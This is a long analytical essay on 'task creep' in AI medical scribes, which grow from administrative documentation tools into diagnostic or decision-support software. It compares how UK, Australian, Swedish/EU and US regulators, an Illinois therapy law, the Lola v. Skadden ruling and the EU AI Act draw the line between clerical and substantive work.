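The regimes overlap more than the table suggests. The MHRA also considers added content, and the Swedish agency examined Tandem's marketing as well as its notes. Human review matters in Britain too, where Bristows thinks a scribe that saved summaries to the record without a clinician's approval would probably be a device. But each regulator gives most weight to a different fact, and that fact determines which of Mr Doyle's summaries it would notice.

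Stated purpose is the easiest reason to apply because the evidence is in documents the maker wrote. It does fairly well on the agreement test once a regulator has explained how it reads those documents. It does badly on the risk test because the reflux summary can delay a heart diagnosis whatever purpose the maker states on its website.

Later use in care is the reason for treating a summary as a medical device that best reflects the actual risk, since the person most likely to be misled is the colleague who reads the note. But nearly everything in a medical record informs later care, so this reason does not separate harmless notes from risky ones, and Rule 11 then puts both in at least Class IIa. The Swedish reasoning would be much easier for other countries to accept if Rule 11 put low-risk scribes in Class I.

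The rules have a perverse effect in this case. The one addition that would probably send Mr Doyle for heart tests, "possible angina", also makes the scribe a medical device in Britain and Australia. The reflux summary, which may keep him on tablets for another month, falls outside the rules. The regulators have a reason to cover software that suggests diagnoses, because it will also suggest wrong ones and doctors often follow wrong advice. But a test based on additions will miss omissions, which were the most common errors in several of the studies of AI notes.

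Reviewability is the only one of the four that depends on the reader. This is an advantage because the reflux summary is fairly safe with the doctor who heard the conversation and much less safe with another reader two weeks later. It also makes reviewability hard to apply, because a maker sells one product to a clinic where both readers work. NHS England's current advice to buyers, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, suggests asking whether the user can still review the transcript once the software has produced its notes, and whether the summary takes its text directly from the transcript or combines information to create something new. These are useful questions, but a clinic could get good answers to both and still send Mr Doyle's colleague the summary without the transcript.

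## How administrative tools take on substantive tasks

The four regulators' answers apply to Mr Doyle's scribe as its maker sells it today. Within a year, the scribe might also code his symptoms, fetch his old test results and list possible diagnoses. This is task creep, the gradual addition of substantive tasks to a tool introduced for administrative ones. Learning to spell pantoprazole would be an ordinary improvement to the scribe, whereas starting to propose a stomach drug would mean taking on part of the doctor's job.

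### How the extra tasks arrive

Administrative tools usually take on substantive tasks when their makers add features. By 2025, some AI scribes could suggest treatments, make follow-up phone calls and draft care plans, according to Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*. A maker can also connect the scribe to more of the patient's record. The scribe may still be drafting a letter, but it now selects from years of documents instead of one conversation. Lyrebird Health, an Australian maker, offers a link to GP practice software that draws on the patient's history, medicines and previous plans, according to Lee's *TGA Regulation and AI Scribes* (2026) on the company's website.

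Advertising can extend a scribe's role without any change to the software, because a doctor who reads that a scribe guides diagnosis may start to use it that way. Australia's health department has also warned that some suppliers tell doctors they can earn 30% more without extra hours or consultations, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety*. A promise about money doesn't make a scribe a medical device, but the software can raise income this way only by affecting what doctors bill, and perhaps which services they offer.

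A maker can also remove the clinician's review, so that notes go straight into the record. Much the same happens when clinicians stop reading the drafts. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that some users of AI products had become complacent and checked outputs less rigorously after a brief trial period. This finding comes from a consultation, not measurements, but it fits the malpractice insurer's warning that review becomes less careful with use.

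A scribe can also take on substantive tasks in two ways that need no decision by its maker. A doctor who can type instructions to the scribe can ask it for "anything I might have missed", and a general-purpose language model can add a diagnosis that nobody requested. In tests by Draper and colleagues, the model added such a diagnosis in four of 56 notes. Both are possible because the model could already attempt the substantive task when the scribe went on sale. The maker therefore has to restrict abilities the model already has, whereas in older software a programmer had to write each new function.

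The MHRA does not treat misuse or unintended output alone as a new intended purpose, so an AI scribe could take on substantive work, through its users' requests or the model's own additions, without a change in its legal status.

### One scribe, step by step

The MHRA's examples of scribes, put in order of increasing responsibility, show how a product could go from typing to ordering tests, though the MHRA did not arrange them as a sequence. The table applies them to Mr Doyle, starting with a scribe that already summarises his consultation.

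| Added task | What the scribe does for Mr Doyle | Device in Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data (example 3) | Puts reflux on his problem list and his tablets on the medication list, and points out that the allergy field is empty | No |
| Codes (example 4) | Offers the code for reflux, because someone said "reflux" | No |
| Letters (example 5) | Drafts a letter to the colleague, with an old cholesterol result from his record | No |
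| "Generated insights" (example 6) | Offers to rewrite the summary with possible diagnoses and follow-up | Yes |
| Suggested diagnoses (example 9) | Analyses the doctor's dictation together with his test results, and puts a likely diagnosis in the report | Yes |
| Orders without review (example 8) | Saves the transcript, decides that he needs an ECG and orders it | Yes |

A secretary could spot an empty allergy field, but the MHRA's third example, "reminders or checks for potentially missing data", could cover much more. If the scribe reminds the doctor that nobody recorded whether the patient's chest tightness eases with rest, the reminder hints at a diagnosis, because that question makes sense only for a patient who might have angina. The MHRA's condition is that the maker doesn't intend the product to derive or recommend new information, and a maker could argue that a blank field contains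 none. The Australian list of administrative functions is narrower on this point, referring to empty fields, incomplete forms and missing administrative information.

The MHRA allows the scribe to match "reflux" to its code, but not to deduce a code from implicit information. Mr Doyle described tightness that starts on the stairs and goes when he stops, so a code for angina would be a deduction. A language model that looks for the code that best fits the conversation could easily choose angina. To keep the scribe administrative, its maker has to instruct the model to code only what the speakers named, and test whether it does.

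Adding letters does not change the scribe's status in Britain either, though of the steps in the table it may affect Mr Doyle's safety most. Before this step, his doctor could check everything in the draft against a conversation she had just had. Once the scribe draws on his record, she also signs off on what it took from documents she may not have opened that day, and on what it left out. Australia's condition that the tool must not decide what is relevant in the record applies at this step.

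In a hypothetical example from the MHRA, an AI scribe becomes a medical device when it offers "generated insights". The maker describes the product in its labelling or promotional material as a documentation tool that adds nothing to what was discussed, and warns users next to the insights feature that it does not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. But the sales material discusses insights, and the interface lets the doctor regenerate a summary that includes them. The MHRA considers this a medical purpose despite the disclaimers.

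The doctor sees the change as one more option on a familiar screen, and the maker may have to add little more than a sentence to the model's instructions. But the change turns a product that was not regulated as a medical device into one that is, probably in Class IIa.

The scribe in example 9 goes further mainly because it may show little or none of the reasoning behind its suggested diagnosis, so the doctor has to rely on the output instead of her own knowledge. This resembles the American concern with independent review.

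The scribe in the MHRA's example 8 both saves the transcript without review and orders tests, so the example doesn't settle the status of a scribe that only saves its notes automatically. Bristows thinks such a scribe would probably be a medical device. A real product could gain both functions gradually. It might first file any note that the doctor has not edited within a day, then let her approve a batch of suggested orders with one click, and finally place the orders without her approval.

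### What the Australian regulator found

The best evidence that administrative tools are already taking on substantive tasks comes from Australia. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a set of slides by an official at the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), describes the regulator's July 2025 report, which followed a consultation with 53 formal submissions and more than 2,300 comments. Developers of AI scribes maintained that their products were not medical devices because they only summarised clinical notes. Users reported that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had identified. The TGA concluded that scribes with this function meet the definition of a medical device and that their suppliers were potentially breaking the law.

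"Frequently" isn't quantified, and people who respond to a regulator's consultation aren't a random sample of users. Draper and colleagues measured a rate, but in only a few simulated consultations. The users' reports also don't distinguish features the makers built from remarks the model added unprompted.

The TGA then reviewed scribes specifically. It identified suppliers, explained the rules to them and asked for information, which they could decline to give. TGA's *Digital Scribes*, the online form for the replies, describes the products as "once simple transcription tools" that were gaining features for clinical inferences, recommendations and diagnostic suggestions. If the TGA thought a scribe was likely to be a device, it would encourage the supplier to discuss how to comply, which could mean withdrawing the product or removing those features.

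On 3 August 2026, Tracey Duffy, head of the TGA's product quality division, told a conference in Sydney that after 12 months the review had "moved into compliance action". The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that she listed concerns about scope creep, AI that influences clinicians' decisions, poor monitoring and a general lack of transparency. She said the audience could see some action in the next 12 months. The action targets suppliers whose scribes operate as medical devices without approval. The TGA plans no new legislation, but it has made software one of 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to the law firm article *Healthcare software* by Williams, Teague and colleagues (2026).

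The TGA published the results on 16 October. It had found about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies and concentrated on the 12 most widely used scribes (Information Age, *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle*, 2026). Eight of the 12 had functions likely to meet the definition of a medical device, two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. It noted that many had begun as transcription and documentation tools, and that some suppliers "may not have previously considered" the device rules.

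Two thirds is a high share, and it probably affects many patients because these are the most popular scribes. The figure can't be applied to the remaining suppliers, most of whom did not reply. It also doesn't show that eight companies broke the law, since the Australian exemption for decision support may cover a product with device functions. Lee, whose company's scribe was among the 12, points out that the TGA reported only totals, tested no products, and did not assess safety or performance. A clinic that uses one of the 12 therefore can't tell from the results whether its scribe is among the eight.

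The review's method also limits the kinds of creep it could find. According to Medical Forum's *Is there a need for regulation of AI scribes*, the review relied on public information and material from developers. Such documents describe features that makers added on purpose, and are unlikely to mention a diagnosis, such as benign enlarged prostate, that the model inserts into one note in fifty. The eight products are therefore good evidence that makers add substantive features, but evidence that models add substantive content unasked still comes from users and from tests like those by Draper and colleagues.

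Some vendors dispute that a recommendation is substantive. In Rheumatology Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, one industry representative argues that a scribe that recommends a treatment path "is not actually deciding an outcome for you" but presenting options. This American distinction between supporting and making a decision matters less in Australia, where a scribe that suggests a treatment is generally a medical device, and supporting the clinician's decision is relevant only to the exemption.

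Makers have continued to widen their products' documentation tasks. In November 2026, six weeks after the TGA published its results, Canberra Health Services chose a scribe called MedTalk AI for use in primary care, emergency departments, specialist clinics and allied health. According to *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* (MacAndrew, 2026), it drafts notes, referral letters and care plans, which clinicians review and approve, and it does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment. It can draft care plans without recommending treatment as long as everything in them comes from the clinician. Care plans consist mostly of treatment and follow-up, so if the clinician mentions only half of the plan aloud and the model fills in the rest under the usual headings, the model is recommending the other half.

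### Growth with certificates: Tandem Health

A tool can also take on substantive tasks lawfully, and the Swedish company Tandem Health has done so in public. Tandem Health lists its announcements by date, which makes the sequence easy to follow:

- In September 2025 it announced that its scribe carried the CE mark, which makers put on devices that meet European rules. It was then in Class I.
- On 16 February 2026 its coding assistant, which proposes diagnosis and procedure codes after a visit, obtained Class IIa certification.
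- On 21 May the scribe itself reached Class IIa.
- On 15 June the company launched decision support, also in Class IIa.

In March, Tandem Health's *Building the AI native operating system for European clinics* described a planned move from automating documentation to supporting "the entire clinical workflow", before, during and after visits. The scribe was already available, while decision support and a tool to highlight a patient's relevant history before the appointment were "coming soon". The history tool would select what is relevant, and this kind of selection makes whole-record summaries hard to call clerical.

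Swedish inspectors thought the scribe's original task already belonged in Class IIa, so its move there from Class I was not itself task creep. According to Tandem Health's *Tandem's AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR*, a notified body audited the technical, clinical and AI-specific evidence, and the certified product has a defined intended use and mandatory human oversight. Tandem uses the certificate as a selling point, but the assessment was independent. Britain and Australia do not require a comparable assessment for a summarising scribe.

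Decision support changes the doctor's work the most. She types a question in plain language, and the answer draws on the visit, clinical guidelines and the clinic's own protocols. In an example from Tandem Health's *Clinical Decision Support is now live*, a GP asked which antibiotic to give a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and had a urinary tract infection. The reply listed the safe options for that stage of pregnancy, in the same chat that had just documented the visit. Each answer links to its source, and Tandem Health says the scribe, the coding assistant and the decision support each have their own Class IIa certificate. The launch was limited to selected European customers, according to Tandem Health's *What's new* (2026).

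Separate certificates are a reasonable way to ensure that each substantive function is checked before it is added, but the functions also affect one another. Suppose Mr Doyle's doctor asks a chat of this kind what to do about symptoms that keep returning. If the answer draws on a draft note that leads with reflux, it will probably concern reflux. An omission in the summary would then distort the software's answer as well as mislead the next doctor, who might take that answer as a second opinion. A notified body that assessed the decision support with accurate notes would learn little about this problem.

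### Growth through an existing contract: Abridge

The US scribe company Abridge added decision support in April 2026, in partnership with UpToDate, a long-established reference service for clinicians. By 17 August more than 300 health systems had adopted it, and Abridge (2026) announced that they could extend it to every clinician, including those who don't use its scribe. Those systems serve more than 250 million patients, though this is not the number whose doctors consulted the software. Abridge's *Context-Aware Clinical Intelligence Available to Every Clinician at Partner Health Systems* also promotes Care Signals, which is meant to close gaps in a patient's care in real time.

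Fewer than five months passed between launch and that announcement, partly because the hospitals already had Abridge's scribe. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge expands AI decision support to more clinicians*, they can deploy the new agent through the infrastructure they had approved for documentation, including its security, governance and connections to patient records. Doctors who use the scribe already have it in their workflow.

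When a hospital adds an agent that gives treatment advice to an AI scribe it has already approved, it makes sense to reuse the security review, because patients' data need the same protection. Reusing the judgment about clinical risk is harder to justify. The committee that approved the scribe would have asked whether its notes were accurate and whether doctors would check them, but it had no reason to ask whether doctors would follow the software's advice on treatment. The hospital should ask that question before it switches the agent on.

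Abridge's decision support could be lawful without FDA review. It may meet the four criteria of the American exemption if it gives professionals recommendations from accepted sources, shows them the basis for each one and avoids urgent decisions. Tandem has added a similar function, which needed an outside assessor in Europe, so hospitals cannot count on the same checks for both.

### What makers must do when a product changes

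Both the MHRA and the TGA expect makers to reassess a product's status whenever they change the product. If an Australian developer adds a function that makes its scribe a medical device, the developer must either stop supplying the scribe until it is on the national register, remove the function, or establish that the scribe qualifies for the decision-support exemption. The TGA applied the duty to reassess to companies in its review, so even a supplier it had judged unlikely to be selling a device must assess each new feature.

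Makers of certified devices have to tell the TGA or the certifying body about significant changes, including changes to the intended purpose, but the maker of an administrative scribe has nobody to notify. That maker decides for itself whether a change has made the scribe more than administrative, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the scribe is still administrative.

Even a careful maker may find it hard to tell when its administrative tool has taken on a substantive task. The TGA's 2025 report acknowledges that products with generative or adaptive AI can change what they do with or without the manufacturer's direct oversight, and that it may be difficult to tell when a significant change has occurred. Developers asked for a clearer definition of "significant". Regulators are working on change control plans, in which a maker describes planned changes and explains how it will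 test them. These plans suit a device whose maker expects to update its model every few months, but they don't help with an administrative scribe because its maker never submits one.

Disclaimers protect makers no more in Australia than in Britain. Australia's regulator, the TGA, rejects them if the product has features consistent with a medical device, even without medical claims. Regulators in both countries prefer safeguards built into the design. An AI scribe might block requests for a diagnosis instead of printing a notice under the answer.

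The TGA also tells health professionals to check regularly whether updates have added functions that may change a product's intended purpose. Lee suggests that practices ask vendors how they will announce such updates. This is good advice, but a GP isn't well placed to decide whether a new panel in her scribe has turned it into a medical device.

### The American rule for mixed products

Section 520(o)(2) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products that combine device and non-device functions, such as a hospital program that both books scans and looks for tumours. The FDA may regulate only the device function, which here is looking for tumours, but it may consider how the booking function affects that work.

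Suppose a maker adds a sepsis alarm to an AI scribe that summarises nurses' and doctors' notes. The alarm is a device function, while the summary, on the maker's reading of the law, is not. If the alarm relies on the summaries, FDA can ask how the alarm performs when a summary leaves out a fever, but it cannot use the alarm as a reason to require proof that the summaries are safe for the doctors who read them.

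The rule lets a maker add a regulated function to an existing product without bringing the product's billing module under device law, while FDA can still examine the connections that might make the regulated function fail. Without the rule, companies would have a strong reason to keep regulated functions out of products that doctors already use, or to sell them separately.

FDA can examine how a product's functions interact only when at least one of them is a device function. If a maker adds exempt decision support to a summarization tool, neither the summary nor the advice is a device function, so FDA would not review whether a bad summary leads to bad advice. A maker could add ten exempt functions in two years, and the product would remain exempt as long as each function met the criteria. The statute's test applies to each function separately, so it does not account for the cumulative effect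 of these additions.

### Why regulators notice late

A test based on stated purpose depends mainly on documents that the maker writes. Some makers describe a new feature accurately when they release it, so the test works immediately. Others add the feature first and update the description later, or mention it only in sales presentations. A regulator that reads the instructions for use will then see a description of an earlier version of the product.

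The documents also can't show behavior the maker did not plan. Suppose an AI scribe adds an unrequested diagnosis to 1% of its notes. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would see this about once a week and might delete each one as a glitch. A tester who ran 50 simulated consultations would have only about a 40% chance of seeing it, because the chance that all 50 notes are clean is 0.99^50, or about 60%. A 95% chance would require roughly 300 consultations. A regulator that tests no products would learn of the problem only if users complained.

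Each step also looks much like the one before it. Someone who has accepted reminders about empty fields won't be surprised by a reminder about a missing symptom or, after that, by a suggested test. If a hospital compares each update only with the previous version, it may never compare the current product with the one it originally approved.

The Australian timetable shows how long detection can take. Public consultation closed on 20 October 2024, and the TGA published its finding about unrequested diagnoses in July 2025. It announced enforcement in August 2026 and gave its count of products in October 2026, almost exactly two years after the consultation closed. *‘Little oversight’* (Attwooll, 2026) reports that, in the meantime, government papers The Guardian obtained under freedom of information laws showed that officials were uneasy about the lack of oversight. By comparison, Abridge took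 less than five months to bring its decision support to more than 300 health systems.

During those two years, the regulator wrote guidance, met suppliers and gave them time to comply, but it first had to find out which products existed. One official account during the review put the number of scribes on the market at 200 (The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?*), while the published outcome counted about 100 suppliers. Both may be right if some suppliers sell several products. The regulator had to estimate because products treated as administrative tools are not kept on a register.

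### The case that the line can be policed

Defenders of the present tests can reply that task creep leaves plenty of evidence, because makers announce new features, usually with a date, to sell their products. Tandem's website shows when it added coding and decision support, and Abridge issued a press release about each expansion. The TGA identified eight likely medical devices among the 12 most popular scribes without testing any of them, which suggests that a purpose test can detect many such products from paperwork alone.

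Enforcement can also be quick once it begins, because a company can disable an "insights" button with an update, which is much easier than recalling a faulty pump from hundreds of hospitals. The TGA can start with education and warning letters, then move to infringement notices, injunctions, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. Harradine says it ranks cases by factors such as the severity of harm, the number of consumers and the supplier's record. The TGA's *Promoting voluntary compliance* invites anyone to report a suspect product at any time. Tandem's certificates show that a company can add substantive tasks and have an outside body assess each one.

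This argument is strong for advertising and for features that makers add deliberately. The main problem there is delay, which regulators could shorten by reading vendors' announcements every month instead of waiting for a year-long review. They could also require makers of administrative scribes to file a short list of functions and update it with each release. This would cost far less than certification, but most countries would probably need new legislation, because device regulators have limited power over products that aren't devices.

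The argument is much weaker for changes that nobody announces. A model may start adding diagnoses after an upgrade that the vendor describes only as an improvement in accuracy. Doctors may start asking the scribe for advice it was never sold to give, or approve its notes without reading them. In each case the product's documents still accurately describe what the maker intends but are no longer a good guide to what the tool does in the clinic.

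Hospitals and makers could detect some of these changes by running a fixed set of simulated consultations after every update and counting the diagnoses, treatments and tests in the tool's notes that no speaker mentioned. Device makers already have to test changes to their products. If regulators asked makers of administrative scribes to publish this count, buyers could check a maker's claim that its tool only documents. Hospitals would still need to look at their own usage records to see what doctors ask the tool for and whether they still read the drafts.

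## The same line in laws on therapy, legal work and high-risk AI

Device law might cause these difficulties, since it relies heavily on what makers write about their own products. Other laws that separate office work from professional judgment offer a way to check this. Illinois lists the tasks that AI may do for therapists. A US appeals court, ruling on a lawyer's overtime pay, considered whether his work involved any legal judgment. The European Union's AI Act exempts some tools because they do not materially influence decisions. If an AI summary is hard to classify under all three, the difficulty more likely comes from the distinction itself than from device law.

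### Three kinds of help for therapists

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. It bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it limits what therapists themselves may do with AI. For that purpose it sorts the work into three categories:

- Administrative support means tasks that help deliver therapy and "do not involve communication". The examples are scheduling and reminders, billing and insurance claims, and drafting general messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice.
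- Supplementary support means help that is neither administrative nor therapeutic communication. The examples are preparing and maintaining client records, "including therapy notes", analysing anonymised data to track progress or identify trends, and finding outside resources or referrals.
- Therapeutic communication means any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. It includes offering emotional support and working with a client on a treatment plan.

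Therapists may use AI for administrative and supplementary support if they keep full responsibility for what it produces. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

The drafting is imprecise in places. An appointment reminder is a communication, so the legislature presumably meant to exclude only therapeutic communication from administrative tasks. The definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so a psychologist and a psychiatrist in the same clinic could use the same AI scribe under different rules.

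Therapy notes are on the supplementary list, so an AI summary of a session is supplementary support, as is a transcript that goes into the client's record. If the therapist records or transcribes the session, she must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must then agree in writing, and accepting broad terms of use is not enough. The client may withdraw that agreement later.

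Device law mostly lacks this middle category. It lets the legislature treat notes as more than office work without treating them as therapy, and it requires a consent form instead of an outside assessment. But consent does not make the summary accurate. Recording the session triggers the duty to get consent, whatever the software does with the recording. A therapist who types rough notes after the session and asks a language model to write them up needs no consent under this Act, although the model may select what to keep in the same way.

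The ban on detecting mental states again raises the question of interpretation. Suppose a client says, "I haven't slept. They'd manage fine without me, honestly." The scribe could write "Poor sleep, feels unneeded at home" or "Poor sleep, possible passive suicidal thoughts". The second note might save the client's life, but it might also be detection that Illinois forbids. Even "feels unneeded" describes a state of mind that the client did not quite state.

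The Act does not define "detect". A narrow reading, covering software that infers distress from a voice or a face, is more plausible because the legislature expressly allows AI to prepare therapy notes, and a note that never mentioned mood would be of little use. A cautious vendor might still instruct its model to leave out anything the client didn't state. As with Australia's added-content test, the next clinician could then miss the most important inference. The therapist also bears the risk of task creep, because if a vendor's update adds a mood score to her notes, she is the one who has "allowed" AI to detect emotions.

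### A lawyer's overtime claim

Lawyers who practise law have no right to overtime pay under the US Fair Labor Standards Act. David Lola, a contract attorney, reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden in 2012 and 2013 and later sued the firm and a staffing company for overtime. According to Law and the Workplace's *Second Circuit Revives Contract Attorneys Misclassification Suit* (2015), he alleged that he was closely supervised and mainly checked which search terms appeared in documents and sorted the documents into categories. According to Farrell Fritz's *When Do Contract Attorneys “Practice Law”?* (2015), his central claim was that tight constraints left him no legal judgment to exercise.

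The trial judge dismissed the suit, finding that Lola had been practising law as North Carolina defines it. On 23 July 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived the suit in *Lola v. Skadden*, saying the judge had erred in treating document review as legal practice "per se" (Courthouse News, 2015). The appeals judges had to assume that Lola's account was true, so they decided only that the kind of work he described could fall outside the practice of law. The parties later settled, and no court established how much judgment he had used.

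Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work* quotes the ruling's best-known sentence, which comes near its end. Under it, someone who reviews documents for a lawsuit is not practising law when doing "tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine". Both sides had agreed to this at oral argument, so the judges did not have to choose between rival definitions. The decision was also a summary order, which does not bind later courts. Lawyers have still discussed the sentence as a test, and the legal software company Relativity used it to ask whether technology should define legal practice.

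### What better machines do to the test

In Lola's case the machine test and the judgment test gave the same result, because software could find search terms and finding them took no legal judgment. The two tests no longer always agree. Suppose a lawyer reviewing emails in a price-fixing case marks every one that contains "rebate". She then decides whether a message to the company's lawyer, copied to the sales team, is privileged, meaning the company may withhold it from its opponent. Finally, she condenses 400 emails into two pages for the partner in charge.

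A machine could do the first task in 2015, and by late 2026 language models can attempt all three, often well. A literal reading of the sentence in *Lola* would make most of her job non-legal work, though the job hasn't changed. She might gain overtime pay, but the client would still be harmed if she handed over a privileged email. The word "entirely" limits this reading somewhat, since a machine arguably doesn't perform a task entirely if a lawyer must check it, but that limit weakens as firms check less.

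Kira Systems, which sells contract-review software, argues in *Implications of Lola v Skadden for document reviewers and their computer replacements* that, on the face of the ruling, a machine can never be guilty of practising law without authorisation, because whatever a machine can do is by definition not the practice of law. On that reading, a chatbot that advised tenants on how to fight an eviction would escape the licensing rules because it was capable of giving the advice.

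Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had already reasoned differently in *In re Reynoso* (2007). It held that a seller of online bankruptcy software had practised law without authorisation. The program selected the legal exemptions a customer should claim, which the court thought went far beyond clerical help.

The sentence in *Lola* makes more sense as an illustration of work without judgment, which is what Lola's complaint was about. On that reading, the privilege decision remains legal practice even if software could match it, so the line for people's work does not move as software improves. That reading leaves open how to treat a summary that the software wrote. If the lawyer adopts the two pages without opening the emails, it is hard to say that anyone exercised judgment about what belonged in them.

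### What the bar asks of a lawyer who uses AI summaries

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, lawyers may not rely on generative AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that requires a lawyer's personal judgment. For other work, how much lawyers must check the AI's output depends on the tool and the task. The association's opinions are influential but not binding, since lawyers answer to the rules of their own states.

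One of its examples is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She does not have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. Testing the tool this way is more practical than reviewing every output, and it resembles the testing a device maker would do.

The more contracts she checks, the more she can rely on the test. If she checks 30 and finds no faulty summary, the true rate of faulty summaries could still be about 9.5%, or 95 in 1,000 contracts, because at that rate a clean run of 30 would happen one time in twenty (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). She also has to decide whether a summary is inaccurate if it leaves out a clause, such as one that cancels the contract on a change of ownership.

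A lawyer owes the client the same duty of competence whether or not summarising is clerical, so the bar association did not need to decide that question. Similarly, California leaves decisions on medical necessity with a licensed professional, whatever software an insurer uses.

### The exceptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies the tool itself, and places its heaviest duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. AI can fall into that class through product law, if it is in a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and the courts. Annex III includes software that evaluates eligibility for essential public assistance, whereas determining eligibility for health benefits counts as administrative under the US device exclusions.

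Under Article 6(3), a provider, the AI Act's term for a maker, can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain them with examples:

- A narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data or detecting duplicates. Sorting school applications by grade qualifies. Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not.
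- Improving the result of a finished human activity, such as polishing a text. The system may refine the result but must not produce a materially different one.
- Detecting decision patterns or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system must work after the human assessment is complete, and it must not replace or influence that assessment without proper human review.
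- A preparatory task, such as indexing, searching or linking files before anyone assesses them. A system that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not qualify.

The reasoning behind all four conditions is that such systems typically do not "materially influence" the outcome. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this as having no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly but does not ask them to assess separately how dangerous the system is.

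No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for departures from an employer's past recruitment decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might meet the condition on decision patterns, but the profiling still makes it high-risk. This rule is a sensible safeguard because an early assessment of someone's reliability can influence every later step of a case, even if the software recommends nothing.

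The exceptions cover only Annex III. An AI scribe that needs an outside assessment under device law, as the Swedish agency concluded Tandem Health's does, would therefore appear to be high-risk through the product route, and its maker could not avoid this by arguing that writing notes is a narrow procedural task. The 2026 amendments direct the Commission to limit requirements that duplicate product law, which may make it easier to comply with both sets of rules.

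The European Commission also rejects the argument that human review keeps a tool in a supporting role. High-risk systems already require human oversight, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by promising it. The reviewer's role counts only as evidence that the tool's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. This is nearly the opposite of the independent-review criterion in US law.

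On task creep, the Commission would assess linked components together if their joint output materially influences a decision. Unlike the US rule for mixed products, this could make a chain of modest modules high-risk as a whole.

### A case summary for a judge

Annex III covers AI that assists judicial authorities in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to particular facts. Recital 61 excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments or communication between staff.

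Suppose Ms Varga fits a kitchen for Mr Lind and sues him for the last €6,000. He replies that the tiles cracked within a month. The court file runs to 300 pages, including an engineer's report attributing the cracks to cheap tiles and an email in which Mr Lind chose those tiles to save money. The court's AI tool summarises the file in two pages for the judge. If the summary includes the report but omits the email, Ms Varga will look careless even if every sentence in it is true.

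The tool probably falls within the listed use. The European Commission places software that transcribes hearings outside it because the software does no analysis, even though transcription mistakes may affect people's fundamental rights. It adds that the conclusion "could be different" if the software also summarises or selects the key arguments. Its fuller discussion gives identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text as an example of going beyond retrieval, which is likely to make a tool high-risk.

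The provider would then turn to the exceptions, but condensing a file is hard to defend as a narrow procedural task. In a visa example, the Commission accepts software that sorts documents into fixed folders, as long as it does not filter out or hide any. Leaving the email out of the only two pages the judge may read comes close to hiding it. The tool also isn't improving finished work, since the judge hasn't started. The same model could meet that condition later if it compared her draft judgment with the file and listed factual points she had not addressed. That use would be more likely to bring the email to her attention.

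The provider's best argument is that the summary is preparatory, because it comes before the judge's assessment and makes no recommendation. Some of the European Commission's examples support this argument. A tool that only extracts the relevant facts from claims and groups similar cases could count as preparatory. Software that reconstructs a timeline of events from the evidence falls outside the listed use, because in the Commission's view it organises the material without evaluating it.

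But a preparatory output must have very little effect on the assessment that follows, and a summary without the email could decide who keeps the €6,000, so the exception should not apply. A timeline can leave out the email just as easily, though. It might list the dates when the tiles went in, when they cracked and when the engineer visited, but skip the day Mr Lind chose them. A provider could call much the same selection of facts a chronology and stay outside the rules.

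The result also depends on who commissions the summary. Software for the parties' own lawyers is not on the list, because those lawyers do not act on behalf of the court. If Mr Lind's lawyer submits the same two pages, the AI Act's rules for court tools don't apply. That is defensible, because Ms Varga's lawyer will read the pages and produce the email. Nobody has the same reason to challenge a summary the court made for itself, and the parties might never see it.

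Courts could also use a general chatbot. According to the European Commission, a provider is offering a high-risk system if it presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote such uses. A user who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties, and this could happen to a court that set up an ordinary chatbot to summarise its files.

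### Registration and the new timetable

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, order corrections and penalise misclassification designed to avoid the rules. The Australian regulator had no comparable register when it tried to count AI scribes. But this duty to register covers only providers whose systems fall within a listed use and who claim an exception. A provider that treats its product as ancillary, and so outside the listed uses, does not have to register it, which gives the maker of a court chronology tool another reason to insist that the tool only organises documents.

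The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Providers must still register exempted systems, but they have to enter less information.

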